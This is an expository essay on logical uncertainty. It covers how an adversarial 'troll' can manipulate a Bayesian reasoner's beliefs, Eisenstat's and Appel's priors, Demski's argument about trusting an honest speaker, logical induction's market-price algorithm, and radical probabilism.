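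So the troll can still use the original halving trick on a light sentence until it runs out of theorems that outweigh that sentence. Even moderately long sentences tend to be very light. If each symbol multiplied a sentence's weight by 1/16, a sentence of thirty symbols would have a weight of about 10^-36, and a guarantee that its probability will stay above that number would be of little practical use.

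Another reader asked whether the beliefs mean anything if a troll can move them freely within the bounds. The reply was that they still come from a probability distribution over propositionally consistent possibilities, and that they converge. Convergence means the troll can cause only finitely many large swings in the belief about any given sentence. But it doesn't help someone who has to act on the beliefs before they converge, and the reasoner can't know when that will be.

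Readers also asked whether the theorems must really be drawn at random. They need not be, because the bound and the convergence proof hold for any order. The reasoner only has to treat the theorems as random draws, and it keeps doing so even when they plainly aren't. Suppose x and not-x again have weight 0.05 each, and the reasoner has seen 200 announcements that leave x open. It would have put the chance of going that long without seeing x or not-x at less than one in a billion, but it still gives at least a 10% chance that one of them comes next.

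In 2016, Demski had hoped for a reasoner that could model how a troll selects its proofs. Eisenstat's reasoner takes the source of its evidence into account, but its theory of that source is fixed and usually false. After a thousand theorems of the form "x implies y", it considers another theorem of that form no more likely than it would have otherwise. One commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty". The bound holds because this fixed theory always gives x the same minimum chance of coming up next, whatever the troll has shown.

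Eisenstat's prior would also be far too slow to use. A truth table for 50 unanalysed sentences has 2^50 rows, or about 10^15, and all known methods of checking propositional consistency can take exponential time in the worst case. The prior is still computable, which is all the theorem requires. Its purpose was to show that an untrollable Bayesian reasoner is possible, and its defenders in the comments did not claim that its probabilities were good.

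### Appel's attempt to learn the constraints

In February 2018, before the illustrated version came out, Alex Appel tried to make the prior more flexible in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. It starts from a variant of Demski's 2012 prior that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, so the prior can give positive probability to an infinite set of axioms such as PA's, and to the possibility that some program prints only truths. A reasoner that has checked many of that program's outputs could then come to trust the rest, even when their proofs are too long for it to find.

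The same change would not work for Eisenstat's prior. One can calculate P(x) because x or not-x almost certainly comes up within a known number of draws. If a single draw can produce an endless list, there may be no way to know how long to wait for x to appear on it.

Appel's solution was to draw programs that check sentences instead of printing them. Each program takes a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a set time. One such program could test for propositional consistency, if the time limit allows. Another could express trust in some other program t by rejecting any list that contains both "t printed z" and not-z. Eisenstat's prior is the special case in which propositional consistency is the only constraint.

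In Appel's version, the process builds up a pool of constraints as it draws sentences. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a program at random, and add it to the pool if it accepts the whole history of sentences so far within its time limit.
2. Draw a sentence s, and test every program in the pool on the history followed by s and on the history followed by not-s.
3. Remove any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
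4. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only s with that of the programs that accept only not-s, and choose between s and not-s with probabilities in that ratio. Programs that accept both have no say.
5. Add the chosen sentence to the history, and remove the programs that rejected it.

If the programs that accept only s have weight 0.03 and those that accept only not-s have weight 0.01, the process adds s with probability 3/4. Appel had first handled disagreements differently, until Daniel Demski pointed out a mistake. Tossing a fair coin would also fail. A process that finds constraints faster than theorems arrive will always have some constraints that fit the past but disagree about the next sentence, and the coin would get half of these cases wrong forever. With weights, a constraint that the theorems obey stays in the pool permanently, while a wrong one drops out the first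 time it loses a disagreement, so the total weight of the wrong ones should shrink towards zero.

Appel hoped that in this way the prior would learn every constraint that the theorems obey and that a program can check in the time allowed, but called the argument for this "handwaving". The prior would also no longer need full propositional consistency. Appel saw that as an advantage, because a reasoner that enforces full consistency can never be unsure about a hard puzzle in propositional logic, and real reasoners often are.

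Appel suggested replacing the full consistency test with an easily computed rule that rejects any list containing some sentences, the statement that together they imply not-z, and z itself. Appel expected the prior to learn this rule and become coherent in the limit, but then found a gap. Suppose the list contains a, b, "a implies not-x" and "b implies not-not-x". The rule allows all four because neither x nor not-x is on the list yet, but it then rejects x because of a, and not-x because of b. A full consistency test would have rejected the fourth sentence.

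Step 3 removes any program that rejects both options, so the rule drops out of the pool when this happens. If the process runs far enough ahead, this will almost certainly happen. The reasoner would therefore come to believe that the rule will one day stop holding, however long the theorems have obeyed it.

Appel proposed to fix this by letting the process stop when it gets stuck. The chances of drawing x and not-x would then no longer add up to 1, so the reasoner would scale them up until they did. For example, if the process drew x first with probability 0.3, drew not-x first with probability 0.1, and stopped before drawing either with probability 0.6, x would get 0.75 and not-x 0.25. Appel later said that a program could still calculate these probabilities to any accuracy in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promised to write up the proof.

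## Learning patterns from proofs, and the alternative of logical induction

A reasoner using Eisenstat's prior cannot learn patterns from the proofs it sees. Suppose someone proves to it, one input at a time, that a program outputs an even number on each of the first thousand inputs. Most people would then expect an even number on the next input. The reasoner has no grounds to expect this, because it models the proved statements as random draws constrained only by propositional logic, which doesn't connect one input with another.

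In 2020, Demski called it "a pretty dumb prior" and thought any other prior that avoids the problem would be similarly dumb. Another argument he made that year gives a reason to think so.

### Trusting a speaker who lists theorems

The argument concerns a Bayesian listener who hears a series of claims. The speaker may choose which claims to make, so the listener conditions on "the speaker claimed X" and not just on X. Demski argued that no such listener can have all four of these properties:

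- A rich hypothesis space, which gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of sentences that a program can list.
- Trust in the speaker's honesty, so that X has probability 1 given that the speaker claims it.
- Minimally consistent beliefs, meaning that P(X) and P(not-X) never add up to more than 1.
- Computable beliefs.

Suppose the speaker is listing the theorems of PA, which a simple program can do. A listener with a rich hypothesis space gives some probability, perhaps one in a thousand, to the speaker following exactly this list. That hypothesis predicts every claim with certainty. If its rivals assign each claim a probability of 1/2 on average, each claim doubles the odds in its favor, and eleven claims raise them from 1:999 to about 2:1. Some rivals will match the list for much longer, but the listener will eventually favor the list over any rival that departs from it.

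The listener is now about 67% confident that the speaker will work through the whole list. Every theorem is on the list, so the listener must give each one at least a 67% chance of being stated eventually. Since the listener is certain that the speaker's claims are true, each theorem must have a probability of at least 67%. Every refutable sentence then has a probability of at most 33%, because its negation is a theorem. If the listener's beliefs were computable, a program could use them to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

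Demski labelled this "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketched the proof. The argument is about what a listener can learn and doesn't require the listener's beliefs to swing. It bears on trolling because Eisenstat's reasoner has every property on the list except the rich hypothesis space. That reasoner is certain that, for every x, either x or not-x will eventually come up, so it gives probability zero to a speaker who lists only the theorems of PA.

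One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about what the theorems are, and give some unclaimed theorem only a 1% chance of coming up. Demski replied that the listener is confident in a particular program's list, which contains that theorem at a definite step, however late. The commenter then suggested that the demanding assumption was that the listener could already reason about everything the speaker would ever claim, rather than that the speaker was honest. Demski agreed, but answered that Bayesian belief leaves no room for consequences one hasn't reached yet: "If a hypothesis implies something, it implies it 'now'."

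The commenter also doubted that the result had much to do with selected evidence, and Demski largely conceded this. He had found the argument while thinking about selected evidence, but thought it would be better framed as a negative result about whether Eisenstat's prior could be modified "to have richer learning".

Another commenter proposed using incomplete hypotheses, which make predictions about some things and leave others open. Suppose Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice questions, and whoever asks then reveals the right answer. One incomplete hypothesis is that the revealed answers are correct, which lets Alice answer any question she has heard before. Another is an exact model of Carol, which lets Alice answer anything Carol asks. Alice can learn both. But to combine them, she would have to answer a new question from Bob by working out what Carol would reveal if she ever asked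 the same question, which could take far more computation than Alice has.

Demski was impressed by how much the commenter got out of incomplete hypotheses, but he considered weakening the assumption of honesty a radical departure from the standard Bayesian treatment. The resulting listener "simply can't conceive of perfect honesty". Demski would have preferred a listener that could suspect the speaker of being perfectly honest and then approximate the consequences.

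### Whether the update has to follow Bayes' rule

Both the trolling theorem and the 2020 argument apply to reasoners that learn by Bayes' rule. Demski had already stopped insisting on this rule in June 2016, when he distinguished trusting a later self's judgement from Bayes-endorsement, which requires the later self's beliefs to match the earlier self's conditional probabilities. Such trust is enough for plan-endorsement, in which the earlier self approves of the plans that look best to the later self.

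For example, suppose the earlier self expects that if a proof of B turns up, its later self will think it over and assign x a probability of either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. If the earlier self trusts that thinking, its probability for x given B is the average, 60%. The later self will never assign 60%, so Bayes-endorsement fails. But the earlier self is still happy for the later self to act on whichever probability it reaches.

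The standard argument for Bayesian updating does not rule this out. The argument is that a bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone who plans to update in some other way. A Dutch book is a set of bets that the person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. But as Demski points out in *Radical Probabilism*, the bookie needs to know in advance how the person will update. The argument therefore applies only to reasoners that know this themselves, and a reasoner that hasn't finished its calculations usually can't predict its own updates.

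### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a way to update beliefs without Bayes' rule. It treats the reasoner's probability for x as the price of a share that pays $1 if x is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at that price. Each day, a program called the deductive process adds theorems to a public list, and the reasoner sets new prices.

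The other participants are traders, programs that use the prices to decide what to buy and sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader's shares have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" that obeys propositional logic and makes the listed theorems true. A trader exploits the market if its losses are bounded across all days and all such assignments but its gains are not.

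Suppose the price of "the program's output on input n is even" always stayed at 50 cents until a proof came out, ten days after trading in it began. A trader that bought one such share every day would never have more than $5 at stake and would gain 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, so its prices would have to rise before the proofs arrived, which means it has to learn the pattern that Eisenstat's reasoner misses. Where there is no pattern that a trader could find efficiently, it learns the frequencies instead. If the late digits of pi are hard to predict, it eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

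Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding such prices. Each day it does the following:

1. It admits one more trader from a list of all the efficient ones.
2. It scales down any order that could lose more than the trader's budget, and combines the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list.
3. It sets prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

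In the last step, if there is only one sentence and the traders would buy more than they sell, the algorithm raises the price until they wouldn't. If they would still buy at $1, they cannot gain by it. With many sentences, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, as long as each trader's order changes continuously with the prices. Without this condition, a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was 50 cents or more, which would leave no safe price. The algorithm halves the gain it permits each day, so the combined order can never gain more than $1 in total. Budgets limit the other traders' losses, so no single trader can gain without limit either.

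Prices change with the balance of orders, so a proof of "x implies t" need not halve the odds of x as it did for the Bayesian. If such proofs have misled the market before, traders can buy x and push its price back up. They can also bet on some sentences and ignore others, much like the incomplete hypotheses in the 2020 discussion. A trader can bet that a speaker's past claims are true without pricing everything the speaker will ever claim.

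### Why the prices settle

Suppose a troll could keep making the price of x fall below $0.30 and then rise above $0.70 forever. Consider a trader that buys one share whenever the price is below $0.30 and it has none, and sells that share once the price is above $0.70. Each cycle earns it at least $0.40, so a thousand cycles earn at least $400. It never holds more than one share, which cost at most $0.30, so it can never be down by more than $0.30, even if x turns out to be false.

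This trader is efficient, since it only has to compare a price with two numbers and remember whether it holds a share. To satisfy the continuity condition, it would phase its orders in over a narrow range of prices. It would therefore exploit the market, which no efficient trader can do to a logical inductor. The same argument works for any two thresholds, however close together, and a price that never settled would have to cross some such pair infinitely often. So every price converges. The trader profits from buying and reselling, so the argument also holds when x is undecidable.

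The Bayesian reasoner in the trolling theorem learns nothing from past swings in its probabilities. In a logical inductor, traders who bet that a swing will reverse make money when it does, and they use that money to bet against the next swing, which counteracts it.

If the deductive process eventually lists every theorem of PA, the limiting prices are coherent with PA. They are also non-dogmatic, meaning that a sentence's price converges to $1 only if PA proves the sentence and to $0 only if PA refutes it. The price of an undecidable sentence therefore converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, whereas Demski's troll could push a Bayesian's belief in such a sentence arbitrarily close to both extremes in turn.

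These results also cover a troll that reacts to the prices. The deductive process has to be a program, but it can read each day's prices before choosing the next theorems. The trader does not need to understand the troll's strategy or know anything about x. The order of the theorems may still affect where the price of an undecidable sentence settles. Eisenstat's prior has an advantage here, since its limit is the same for every order.

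### A guarantee about the long run

The definition of a logical inductor doesn't bound how many times a price can swing before it converges. If someone changes a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor, so x could swing a million times before settling. The algorithm does imply some bound, because the trader that profits from the swings can gain only a finite amount. But this bound doubles with each place the trader is further down the list, so it is far too large to be useful. No program can tell in general when a price has come within 1/4 of its limit, since such a program could be used to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

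Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to reason about. One critic, IAFF User 240, called the difficulty of getting stronger, uniform guarantees "a failure of the framework". The critic argued that the idea of efficient traders was new and open to criticism, and was probably the wrong approach if it made the most obvious improvement unreachable. Another commenter replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results, and that logical induction was meant to show that one method could have certain desirable properties at all. That defence is fair, but it does not remove the practical weakness, which logical induction shares with Eisenstat's prior.

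Demski has pointed out another drawback, which is that a trader can profit only by predicting what the market doesn't already know. When general relativity explained a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit, most people counted this in the theory's favour. A trader would have earned nothing for explaining the oddity, because the price of a known fact is already $1. A Bayesian can score a new hypothesis against all the old evidence, and Demski was reluctant to rule that out completely.

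The three kinds of reasoner compare as follows:

| Reasoner | Computable | Updates by Bayes' rule | Converges in any order | Learns patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on theorems or their provability | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the prior |
| Eisenstat's prior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logical inductor | Yes | No | Yes, if a program generates the order | Yes, eventually, if an efficient trader could profit from them |

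### Radical probabilism

In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski used this contrast to argue that Bayes' rule is not the only rational way to change one's mind. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed a similar view, apparently without logical uncertainty in mind. On this view, almost any single change of belief can be rational, but a sequence of changes must meet certain conditions. One is that beliefs eventually settle, which Demski supports with a version of the buy-low, sell-high argument.

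Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee this. Suppose someone estimates a coin's chance of heads with Laplace's rule, which divides the number of heads plus one by the number of tosses plus two. The coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and keeps alternating, with each run five times as long as the last. The estimate is about 0.86 after the first run, 0.19 after the second, 0.83 after the third and 0.17 after the fourth, and it keeps swinging. A Bayesian could add hypotheses about such runs, but would then have to handle other sequences that cause similar trouble. Demski allowed that some general prior might guarantee convergence, but suspected that any prior that did so for logic would be uncomputable or "really dumb".

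A reader asked which bookies should count, since one with enough computing power could work out how the reasoner operates and exploit it. Demski's answer followed logical induction, which counts only efficient strategies but does not require them to be certain of winning. A trader that bets on a swing may get stuck with a losing share, which is acceptable if its losses are limited. A traditional Dutch book, however, must win whatever happens, so someone who accepts only that kind has less reason to accept this argument for convergence.

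Another condition is self-trust, which is similar to the condition Demski used for plan-endorsement in 2016. Logical induction weakens it slightly, because the full condition fails for some sentences that refer to the reasoner's own beliefs. Suppose x is the sentence "my probability for x tomorrow will be below 1/2". If you learned that your probability for x tomorrow would be 40%, you should conclude that x is certainly true, whereas self-trust would require you to give it a 40% chance.

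Philosophers have also questioned Bayes' rule for reasons unrelated to proofs. When a Bayesian learns E, the probabilities of other claims given E stay the same, a property called rigidity. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that these probabilities should sometimes change, because learning that E is true may also change our views about what makes it true. Jeffrey also rejected rigidity as a general requirement, and Yablo's alternative generalises one of Jeffrey's update rules so that learning E can change both the probability of E and the probabilities of the different ways E could be true.
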